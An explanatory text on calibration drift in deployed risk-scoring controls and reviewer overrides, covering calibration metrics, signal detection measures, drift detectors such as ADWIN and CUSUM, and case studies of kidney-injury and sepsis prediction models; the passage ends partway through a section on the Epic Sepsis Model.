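# Drift in risk-score calibration and reviewer overrides in deployed safety systems

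## Risk scores, reviewers and how drift in each is measured

Many institutions use two steps to find a few harmful cases among many harmless ones. A statistical model gives each case a risk score, and a person then reviews the cases that score above a threshold and decides what to do about them. Hospitals use this method to watch for deteriorating patients, banks use it to assess loan applications, and companies that run language models use it to catch dangerous requests. A *control* is the whole arrangement meant to stop the harm: the score, the threshold, the reviewer and the action that follows.

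Both the model and the reviewer can change once the control is in use. Developers fit the model, or *risk estimator*, to past cases, and later cases may differ. Reviewers may tire, come to rely on the score, or be replaced. An institution can detect changes in the model by comparing scores with outcomes, and changes in the reviewers by comparing their decisions with the score's recommendations and, where possible, with what was actually true of the case.

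Suppose a control receives 1,000 cases a month, with an average stated risk of harm of 10%. Cases that score at or above the *review threshold* of 20% go to a reviewer, who either stops each one or lets it through. The reviewer receives 100 cases, whose scores average 30%, and the other 900 go through without review. The institution later learns which of the cases it let through did harm. It may never learn what the stopped cases would have done, but for now we assume that every outcome is known.

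The threshold reflects a judgement about how many unnecessary reviews are acceptable to catch one harmful case. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with surgery for ovarian tumours. A surgeon who performs extensive surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By the same arithmetic, a team that sets its review threshold at 20% accepts four unnecessary reviews for each harmful case among those scoring right at the threshold. This ratio holds only if a score of 20% corresponds to a 20% risk.

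### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. If scores are well calibrated, about 10% of the cases scored 10% turn out harmful. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones, whatever their numerical values. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

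The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while calibration fails completely. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change the AUROC, but the risks would then be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

The same problem occurs less drastically in real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated their risk. At a 20% risk threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. An institution that looked only at the AUROC would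 have preferred NICE Framingham, despite its selecting nearly twice as many men.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio. Write pᵢ for the stated risk of case i, and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. Then

O:E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ

The stated risks in the example add up to 100 expected harmful cases. If 150 cases turn out to be harmful, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.5, so harm is 50% more common than the scores imply. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the scores were right, the count would fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 months out of 20. Detection algorithms make such comparisons automatically as outcomes come in.

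The ratio describes the average, while a threshold acts on single cases. To get from one to the other, statisticians work on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. They fit the model

logit P(yᵢ = 1) = α + logit(pᵢ)

in which α, the *calibration intercept*, is the one unknown. It is zero when the scores are right on average, positive when they are too low and negative when they are too high. In the example the log-odds of 15% are −1.73 and those of 10% are −2.20, which puts the shift at about 0.46. This multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.59.

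If the shift is uniform across cases, a case scored 13.6% now carries a 20% risk. Because the threshold is still a score of 20%, it misses every case scored between 13.6% and 20%, although all of them are now risky enough to deserve review. A case scored exactly 20% now has a risk of about 28%, so the institution has in effect moved from accepting four wasted reviews per harmful case to accepting two and a half, without anyone deciding to do so.

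The true shift is at least 0.46, because that figure comes from the two averages. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) proves that a correction taken from averages is too small whenever the scores are spread out, as the scores of any useful model are. The gap can be large, as it was for ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian cancer model. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 and an O:E ratio of 1.23. That ratio implies about 353 expected malignant tumours and a shift of about 0.37 between the averages, but the intercept fitted case by case was 0.81. In the running example, too, the true boundary is somewhat below 13.6%, and the band of missed cases is wider.

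For cases where only summary figures are available, Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer an approximation that also uses the variance of the scores. In their simulations, it removed at least half of the error for models with an AUROC up to 0.9. It did worse than using the averages alone in only one setting, a rise from 10% to 15%, like the one above, with an AUROC over 0.93.

A shift need not be uniform. The *calibration slope* is the coefficient β in

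logit P(yᵢ = 1) = α + β · logit(pᵢ)

and its ideal value is 1. Below 1, the scores are too extreme: too high for the riskiest cases and too low for the safest. Above 1, they are too timid. Some works, among them *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, report the α of this joint fit as the calibration intercept. That number describes cases with a stated risk of 50%, where the logit is zero, and for a rare harm hardly any case is near 50%. Anyone comparing intercepts over time should check that they come from the same fit.

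*Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* gives an example of a poor intercept with a sound slope. The score predicts whether the heart of a patient in cardiac arrest outside hospital will start beating again. In Chiayi City, Taiwan, the intercept was +0.71 and the slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval that included 1. The predicted chances were too low, but the score still separated the patients properly.

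Neither the O:E ratio nor the calibration slope is enough alone. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. One model estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. Among 38,642 patients its O:E ratio was 1.01, which looks excellent, but its slope was 0.72 because it overstated the risk of patients with high scores. The other model estimates the risk that breast cancer returns within five years. Its slope of 1.10 was close to ideal, but its O:E ratio was 1.27, which means it understated risk overall.

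The *calibration curve* gives a fuller picture by plotting the observed frequency of harm against the stated risk. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Analysts often plot ten groups of cases instead of a smooth curve, but Riley and colleagues show that this can hide errors. In the heart-attack data, nine of the ten groups had stated risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the points did not show how the model performed at higher risks, where it was most wrong. A control depends on calibration near its threshold, and miscalibration elsewhere can be harmless. The heart-attack model was accurate between 5% and 10%, where the stated risk is more likely to change a decision, and doctors would treat a patient with a very high risk of death much like one with a high risk.

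A precise calibration curve needs many outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At 100 to 150 harmful cases a month, the example control would need about two months of complete outcomes to reach that minimum.

Machine-learning researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the cases into bins by score and compute

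ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |o_b − p_b|

where n_b of the N cases fall in bin b, o_b is the share of them that turned out harmful and p_b is their mean stated risk. The absolute value removes the direction, so a model that misses harm and one that exaggerates it can have the same ECE. The result also depends on the bins. If scores are too high in one half of the range and too low in the other, a single wide bin can make the errors cancel to zero. Very narrow bins hold few cases, and random noise in each then adds up as if it were miscalibration. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the binned figure can lie above or below the true error in a finite sample, and that adding bins does not always help.

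The problem gets worse when scores cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured how well the language model GPT-5.2's stated confidence matched its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Most of the stated confidences were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% depending on whether the analysis used 10 bins or 20. A monitoring team that changes its bins between two reports can therefore create apparent drift. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict the outcome from the score and measuring the score's error against the classifier's predictions.

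The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated risk and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and no set of wrong probabilities can beat the true ones on average. However, the score mixes calibration with discrimination and changes with the *base rate*, the share of all incoming cases that are harmful. A model that gives every case the base rate as its score has a Brier score of 0.25 when half the cases are harmful and 0.09 when a tenth are. Suppose 40 of the 150 harmful cases in the example are among the 100 flagged cases and 110 are among the rest. If we treat every case as having its group's average score, the Brier score rises from 0.086 before the drift to 0.123 after it. Perfectly recalibrating the two groups would lower it only to 0.121. Nearly all of the rise therefore comes from harm being more frequent, which makes outcomes harder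 to predict, rather than from error in the scores.

### Overrides and agreement

An *override* is a reviewer's decision that goes against the score's recommendation. A reviewer may release a case that the score flagged, or stop one that it did not flag. Only the first kind is possible in the example, because the reviewer never sees the 900 unflagged cases. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that reviewers saw, and the *agreement rate* is one minus the override rate. If the reviewer releases 64 of the 100 flagged cases, the override rate is 64% and the agreement rate is 36%.

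Some agreement would occur even if reviewer and score had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for it:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. A well-known weakness of kappa is that it also depends on how the agreed cases divide between yes and no. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates this with pairs of raters who agree on 85 cases in 100. Kappa is 0.70 when the agreed cases are 40 yes and 45 no, but 0.32 when they are 80 yes and 5 no. A falling kappa may therefore mean that the cases have changed while the reviewers have not. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another index, the B-statistic, which is 0.72 for the first table and 0.82 for the second.

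Kappa is not useful in a control like the example. Every case the reviewer sees has the same recommendation, so chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero whatever the reviewer does. To get a useful kappa, the institution would have to send reviewers some unflagged cases as well, or compare two reviewers with each other.

*Override performance* compares how the overridden cases turned out with what would have happened if the reviewer had followed the score. Agreement figures don't measure this, so they can't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose 5 of the 64 released cases did harm and 59 did not. Following the score would have prevented the five harms but also stopped 59 harmless cases. Whether the reviewer chose well depends on how serious each kind of error is.

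### A reviewer's sensitivity and strictness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two things that both affect a reviewer's override rate. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells harmful cases from harmless ones. *Strictness* is how readily the reviewer stops a case when in doubt. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, an observer has to set a criterion, the level of evidence sufficient for saying yes, and can move it as the rewards and penalties change. A reviewer whose manager complains about delays may raise the criterion and stop fewer cases without becoming worse at judging them.

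Two rates are needed to tell these apart. The hit rate H is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer stops. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

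c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means greater sensitivity. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards answering "no", which here is leniency, and a negative c means strictness. The formulas give no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as happens with small samples, so analysts apply a correction in those cases.

If a share π of the flagged cases is harmful, the override rate is 1 − [πH + (1 − π)F]. The rate depends on π as well as on the reviewer's H and F. The table applies this formula to the example.

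| Situation | Harmful share of flagged cases | H | F | d′ | c | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 64% |
| Reviewer becomes more lenient | 30% | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 74% |
| Reviewer loses sensitivity | 30% | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 58% |
| Scores drift, reviewer unchanged | 40% | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 57% |

The lenient reviewer and the less sensitive one miss the same share of harmful cases, but the override rate goes up for one and down for the other. A reviewer who has lost half their sensitivity produces almost the same override rate as an unchanged reviewer working with a score that now understates risk, so nobody could tell from the rate alone which had happened.

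Estimating H and F requires cases whose true status is known. One option is to add such cases to the reviewer's ordinary queue as *seeded test items*.

### Where drift comes from

*Calibration drift* is a change over time in the relation between predicted risk and observed frequency. Most of its known causes appear in the medical literature on why models fail at a new hospital or in a later year.

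- **Base rate.** Harm becomes more or less common for reasons that the model's inputs do not capture, so the scores stay where they were while outcomes move.
- **Case mix.** Different kinds of cases arrive, for instance because other doctors begin to refer patients, and the model may be less accurate for the newcomers.
- **The link between inputs and outcome.** The same inputs come to carry a different risk, as when fertility clinics began to transfer fewer embryos and to freeze more of them, one of the examples that Van Calster and colleagues give in 2019.
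- **Data recording.** A laboratory changes its test kit or an office its codes, and the model receives different numbers for the same facts.
- **The response to the score.** People act on high scores and prevent some of the harm, after which the high scores look too high.
- **The reviewers.** Their sensitivity or strictness changes, which moves the override rate and also alters which outcomes anyone gets to see.

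The causes can have opposite effects. Developers built a model of obstructive coronary disease on patients of whom 31% had the disease, and others tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The predicted risks were too high there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher prevalence alone would be expected to make them too low. A rise in the base rate is therefore not enough to predict whether scores will be too high or too low.

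### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Every measure of calibration needs outcomes, called *labels*. *Delayed labels* are outcomes that become known only long after the decision. Nobody can fully check a five-year forecast of cancer recurrence until five years have passed, and by then the institution may have replaced the model or the reviewers.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that are visible only for some cases because the decision itself hides the others. A judge who detains a defendant will not learn whether that person would have fled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias, a related problem long known in medicine, in which estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong because only patients who look ill receive the definitive test. A model trained on such records estimates something narrower than its users suppose. According to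 *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it estimates the risk of people whom a human had already judged to be at risk. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, adds that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that system is supposed to improve.

In the example, the scores were perfectly calibrated in the month before the drift, and 100 cases were harmful. Suppose the reviewer from the table's starting row stops 25 harmful cases and 11 harmless ones that month. The institution then sees outcomes for only the remaining 964 cases. Based on their scores, about 89 should be harmful, but only 75 are, so the O:E ratio is 0.84. The model is sound but appears to overstate risk because a competent reviewer has stopped many of the harmful cases. After the drift, the same reviewer would reduce the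 visible ratio from 1.5 to about 1.3. Recovering the true ratio requires either outcomes for some of the stopped cases or assumptions about how the reviewer chose them.

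## Kidney-injury prediction in hospitals: detecting calibration drift

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that patients can develop within days of entering hospital. Doctors diagnose it mainly from blood tests, so a hospital soon learns whether a patient with a high risk score developed it. That speed makes kidney injury a good case for studying how calibration drifts and how soon a hospital could notice.

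### Seven models over nine years

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from the records of patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. They then tested the models, unchanged, on admissions from each of the next nine years. The methods included logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics on the log-odds scale, as well as random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks. Because the study used past records, no doctor had changed a patient's treatment in response to these scores.

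All seven models kept their discrimination, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but all increasingly overestimated risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. Meanwhile, the patient population grew older, more patients had a history of cancer or diabetes, and the use of various medicines increased.

If the average stated risk had stayed at 7.7%, the fall in incidence alone would have lowered the observed-to-expected ratio to about 0.81. That is a shift of −0.23 in log-odds, so a patient with a stated risk of 20% would have had a true risk of about 16.5%. The error could have been larger, because a model that counts age and illness as risk factors raises its scores as patients become older and sicker. This happened with EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Between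 2001 and 2011, its average stated risk in Britain and Ireland rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its observed-to-expected ratio halved, from 0.73 to 0.37.

The random forest and the neural network drifted less than the regressions. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same data, Davis (2017) links all the models' overprediction to the falling rate of injury, and the differences between models to changes in how strongly particular patient characteristics predicted injury. The thesis also covers models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) developed these models on 2006 admissions in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, and found that changes in the mix of patients harmed the random forest, the neural network and a logistic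 regression with a penalty on large weights (the L2 penalty) less than the other models.

A likely reason is that an ordinary regression gives each characteristic the same weight in every patient, unless its developers specify otherwise. If age matters more in diabetics than in other patients, the regression's single weight for age is a compromise that fits the original mix of patients and becomes wrong when that mix changes. A random forest can learn a separate effect of age for diabetics.

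This advantage does not hold everywhere. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical forecasting, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope near 1 in later periods. Slopes were between 0.88 and 0.93 for random forests and for boosted trees, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Hospitals cannot rely on their choice of method to prevent drift, and even the steadiest of the veterans' models needed checking.

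### A calibration curve updated patient by patient

An annual check can leave a drifting model in use for most of a year. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, describe a system that updates a calibration curve as each outcome arrives. It calculates a series of errors from the curve and raises an alarm when recent errors are larger than older ones.

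The system updates the curve by online stochastic gradient descent, a method that makes a small correction after each case instead of refitting the curve to all the data. The simplest curve to illustrate this with is a straight line on the log-odds scale, logit(q) = α + β · logit(p). Here p is the model's stated risk and q is the curve's current estimate of the true risk of such patients. When outcome y arrives, the correction is

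α ← α + η(y − q)

β ← β + η(y − q) · logit(p)

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01 and the curve starts on the diagonal, with α = 0 and β = 1. A patient with a stated risk of 20% who stays well lowers α by 0.002, and one who develops kidney injury raises it by 0.008. If one in five such patients is injured, the steps nearly cancel and the curve barely moves. If only one in eight is injured, the downward steps outweigh the upward ones and the curve falls below the diagonal. A higher learning rate makes the curve respond sooner to real change but also move more by chance.

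The error for each new patient is the distance between q and p. The simpler difference between the stated risk and the patient's outcome would be much noisier. For patients with a true risk of 20%, even a perfect model would have an average absolute difference of 0.32, because each patient either develops the injury or does not. The curve averages out most of this variation, which makes a rise in its distance from the diagonal easier to see.

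### Comparing older errors with newer ones

To decide whether the error has risen, the system uses an *adaptive sliding window*, a stretch of recent errors whose length changes with the data. In ADWIN, the usual form of this method, the algorithm tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ errors and a newer part with n₁. It reports a change when the averages of the two parts differ by more than

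ε = √[(2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′)] + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′)

with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and δ′ = δ/ln(n₀ + n₁). Here σ² is the variance of the errors in the window, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. After an alarm the algorithm discards the older part and continues with the newer one. While nothing changes, the window grows and the test becomes more sensitive.

With δ = 0.01 and errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the averages must differ by about 2.2 points to trigger the alarm if each part contains 500 errors, but by only 0.28 points if each contains 5,000. A sudden rise of 1.5 points, about the size of the total fall in incidence among the veterans, would therefore trigger the alarm only in the larger window. The curve adds further delay because it moves only after data from some patients have come in.

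The formula assumes that successive errors are independent, but errors read from the same slowly moving curve depend on one another, so a hospital should not treat δ as its actual false-alarm rate. It can estimate that rate by running the detector on simulated outcomes from a model known to be calibrated.

Repeated checking also leads to more false alarms. If a detector had a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and the days were independent, it would have a 97% chance of raising at least one in a year. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) points out that researchers usually test whether detectors find artificial changes and pay less attention to the false alarms that build up in continuous use until staff tire of them. Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem because they keep their error rate however often someone checks.

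Davis and colleagues report that their system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. With each alarm, it returns a window of recent data that the hospital can use to update the model. In the simulations, most of the data in these windows came from after the drift began. This is useful because older data would bias the updated model towards conditions that no longer hold.

The window may still be too short for the update the hospital wants to make. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, describes the trade-off in choosing its length. A short window follows a fast change but may hold too few patients to fit a model, while a long one may lag behind. The developers chose the latest 2,000 patients. In *When to Retrain After Drift*, Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026) propose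 a test that uses only the data to estimate how much must arrive after a sudden change before retraining is stable. They designed it for streams in which each state depends on the one before, as in a physical system, and a sequence of separate patients may not behave this way.

### Cumulative-sum and weighted charts

Control charts from industrial inspection are a simpler way to watch for drift. Menelaus, a software library of drift detectors, lists among its references Ewan Page's 1954 paper *Continuous inspection schemes*, which introduced the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. Both CUSUM and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) can run on the gap between expected and observed cases. For month t, with Eₜ expected and Oₜ observed cases, the standardised gap is

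dₜ = (Eₜ − Oₜ) / √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

which is positive when the model overstates risk. The two charts then compute

CUSUM: Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k), with an alarm when Cₜ > h

EWMA: Wₜ = λdₜ + (1 − λ)Wₜ₋₁, with an alarm when |Wₜ| > L · √[λ/(2 − λ)]

CUSUM subtracts an allowance k each month so that small chance gaps do not add up, and the sum never falls below zero. This version detects only overstated risk. A second sum with the sign of dₜ reversed would detect understated risk. EWMA averages all past gaps and gives less weight to older ones.

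Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, each with a stated risk of 7.7%, and the true risk falls to 6.2% at the start of month 3. At the stated risk, the hospital expects 77 cases of kidney injury a month, with a standard deviation of 8.4. The table uses common settings of k = 0.5 and h = 5 for CUSUM, and λ = 0.2 and L = 2.96 for EWMA. These EWMA settings give a limit of 0.99.

| Month | Observed cases | Gap dₜ | CUSUM Cₜ | EWMA Wₜ |
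|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 73 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 66 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 60 | 2.02 | 2.32 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 64 | 1.54 | 3.36 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 57 | 2.37 | 5.24 | 1.14 |

Both charts raise an alarm in month 6, the fourth month after the change. A rule that checked each month separately for a gap of three standard deviations would not have raised one. With these settings, each chart takes about ten months on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM also estimates when the drift began. It was last at zero in month 2, so a hospital updating its model would use the data from month 3 onwards. EWMA shows the recent size of the gap more directly, though with a lag.

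A gradual drift takes much longer to detect. If the same fall were spread evenly over nine years, with no random variation, CUSUM would not reach its limit until month 55. Random variation would often trigger the alarm earlier, and a hospital system with many more admissions would detect the drift sooner. Still, a single hospital could use an increasingly miscalibrated model for years before this chart gave a warning.

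Both charts track only the total number of cases, so, like the observed-to-expected ratio, they can miss a change in the calibration slope. The running calibration curve of Davis and colleagues can show one. A hospital using charts could detect some of these changes by keeping a separate chart for each risk band.

### Recalibrating or refitting

Once a hospital has found drift, it has to decide how much of the model to change. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) reviews the main options. The smallest change is a new intercept, which moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. The next smallest also corrects the slope. Neither normally changes the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same. If the ranking has deteriorated, the hospital has to re-estimate the weights of individual predictors, or refit the whole model and perhaps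 add new predictors. A refit can correct more, but it needs more data because it has many more parameters to estimate.

Refitting a model's intercept cannot correct a faulty slope. *Against reflexive recalibration* cites two dementia models that still understated low risks and overstated high ones after researchers had refitted the intercept. It also cites a model of cardiometabolic disease that overestimated risk in an Australian study, partly because its developers had defined cardiovascular disease differently than the study did. Recalibration would make the model's predictions match the Australian definition, but a hospital should first decide whether that definition describes the disease it wants to predict.

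*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing among ways to update a model. The test selects the simplest update that is no less accurate than more complex ones, and it accounts for the uncertainty of small samples. It works for both regression and machine-learning models.

Some models update continuously instead. In the Bayesian methods that Jenkins and colleagues describe, new data adjust the previous estimate. A *forgetting factor* reduces the influence of older evidence. At a factor of 0.99, that evidence loses about 1% of its weight at each update. The hospital still has to choose the factor, and they list this choice and the handling of sudden changes as unsolved problems.

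### When to update

Many developers update their models on a fixed schedule. QRISK, the British model of cardiovascular risk, is updated every year. Jenkins and colleagues object that a patient's calculated risk then jumps on the day of the update even though nothing about the patient has changed. After finding that the veterans' models drifted at different rates, Davis and colleagues argued in 2017 that hospitals should respond to periods of rapid drift rather than limit themselves to annual or biannual updates. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the group works, calls predefined schedules inefficient and sometimes detrimental.

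Updating a model can worsen its calibration because of chance variation in the new data. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a population whose event rate stayed constant, and every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating did. In simulations where the event rate rose or fell, the intercept of the unchanged model moved steadily away from zero, and updating helped. When the rate fell, the choice of updating method made little difference. Quarterly Bayesian updating gave the best intercepts, but those from the other methods were within 0.02 of them.

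The size of this effect depends on how much data each update uses. At the hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, an intercept estimated from one month of data has a standard error of at least 0.12. The shift among the veterans was 0.23 over nine years, or about 0.026 a year, so a typical chance error from one monthly update would equal more than four years of real drift. With a full year of data, the standard error falls to about 0.034, and an occasional update begins to make sense.

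The case against scheduled updating is less clear in real data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared strategies on records of lung-transplant patients and found that frequent recalibration did best. Frequent recalibration was also the least sensitive to the interval between updates and to the amount of old data included. One strategy used a *closed test*, which moves from the existing model to a simple recalibration and then to a refit only if the data justify the extra complexity. Using only the latest quarter's data, the closed test kept the existing model 12 times out of 24, changed the intercept three times, changed the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times. With the previous quarter's data included as well, it kept the existing model 16 times and never refitted it.

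These results are compatible if the harm from a mistaken update depends on the update's size. Recalibration estimates one or two numbers, so a hospital with enough recent outcomes can do it regularly at little risk. A refit estimates many numbers and usually requires new validation, so it is more sensible to wait for evidence that the ranking or the weights have changed. Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* combines the running curve, the alarm and the choice among updates into one procedure along these lines. Tanner et al. (2024) reach a similar view from a survival model for cystic fibrosis and recommend a standing, data-driven process for updates.

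### Three conditions in two German hospitals

Calibration can drift without making a model less useful. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), by researchers at the health-software company Dedalus HealthCare and academic colleagues, tracked models that predict kidney injury, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and delirium. The team trained a separate model for each condition at each of two German hospitals, then tested the models on data from later years, 2018 to 2021 at a community hospital and 2019 to 2021 at a heart and diabetes centre.

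No model's AUROC changed significantly between years. At the community hospital, however, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher risks, and the heart centre's sepsis model shifted slightly. The kidney-injury models did not drift at either hospital. The expected calibration error showed no clear upward trend for any model. This may be because the team used bins with equal numbers of patients, and when a condition is rare, most of those bins hold only low-risk patients.

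The team tested whether kidney injury looked more stable only because it was more common and gave them more data. They reduced the number of patients and the incidence, but no shift appeared. Their preferred explanation is that kidney injury was identified by fixed laboratory criteria, while sepsis and delirium were identified by discharge diagnosis codes, which change with coding habits. The heart centre had also made great efforts to recognise delirium, and the recorded incidence of delirium had risen. Part of the apparent drift may therefore come from changes in how staff record a disease, in which case recalibration would adjust the model to the hospital's coding.

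To find out whether the shifts mattered, the team used *decision curve analysis*, which weighs correct alerts against unnecessary ones:

net benefit = (TP / N) − (FP / N) · t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and unnecessary alerts among N patients, and t is the risk threshold. The team adjusted each year's data to the same incidence and found no significant difference in net benefit between any two years at the thresholds of interest. They concluded that the calibration shifts had not affected clinical utility.

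At the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although about 1.7% had sepsis in both years. Staff would have had to answer 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients, and nearly all of these must have been unnecessary because the number of sepsis cases was about the same. The paper calls the increase slight and connects it with longer patient records, which contain more observations. Records also grew longer at the heart centre, but alert rates there stayed level.

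Net benefit gives these alerts little weight because the threshold was low. At the team's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, about 36 unnecessary alerts count as much as one patient correctly flagged, so the 53 extra alerts cancel out the benefit of correctly flagging about one and a half patients per 1,000. That trade-off may be reasonable if an alert only leads to closer observation. But the formula assumes that staff respond to the last alert of the day as carefully as to the first. The team warns that too many unnecessary alerts can make users less responsive, an effect that a study of past records cannot measure.

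The study also counted an alert at any point in the stay as correct, even after the disease had begun, because discharge codes do not record when a condition started. Its figures therefore measure recognition as well as prediction. In an earlier live test, the group's models averaged an AUROC of 94.2% at discharge, compared with 94.8% on past records, but AUROC does not show whether calibration has held. The team plans to repeat the full evaluation on deployed models.

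The same gap affects kidney-injury prediction more widely. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that studies of machine-learning models for the condition seldom reported calibration. The paper concludes that local recalibration helps a model work at a new hospital more than a complex architecture does. A hospital that adopts a model without a published calibration curve has to measure calibration on its own patients to get a baseline for detecting drift.

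## Sepsis alerts: scores that change the outcomes they predict

In the veterans' kidney study, no doctor acted on the scores. When staff do act on them and prevent some of the predicted harm, a hospital that compares scores with outcomes is partly measuring the effect of its own response.

In sepsis, an infection leads to organ failure. Sepsis alerts are designed to prompt early treatment with antibiotics and fluids, which improves survival. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software. The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Version 2, from 2022, uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues,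 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. An override here is a clinician's decision not to treat after an alert.

### The first version at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was poor. At the alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the septic patients the model identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

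Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic defined sepsis when developing the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, similar to Michigan's result.

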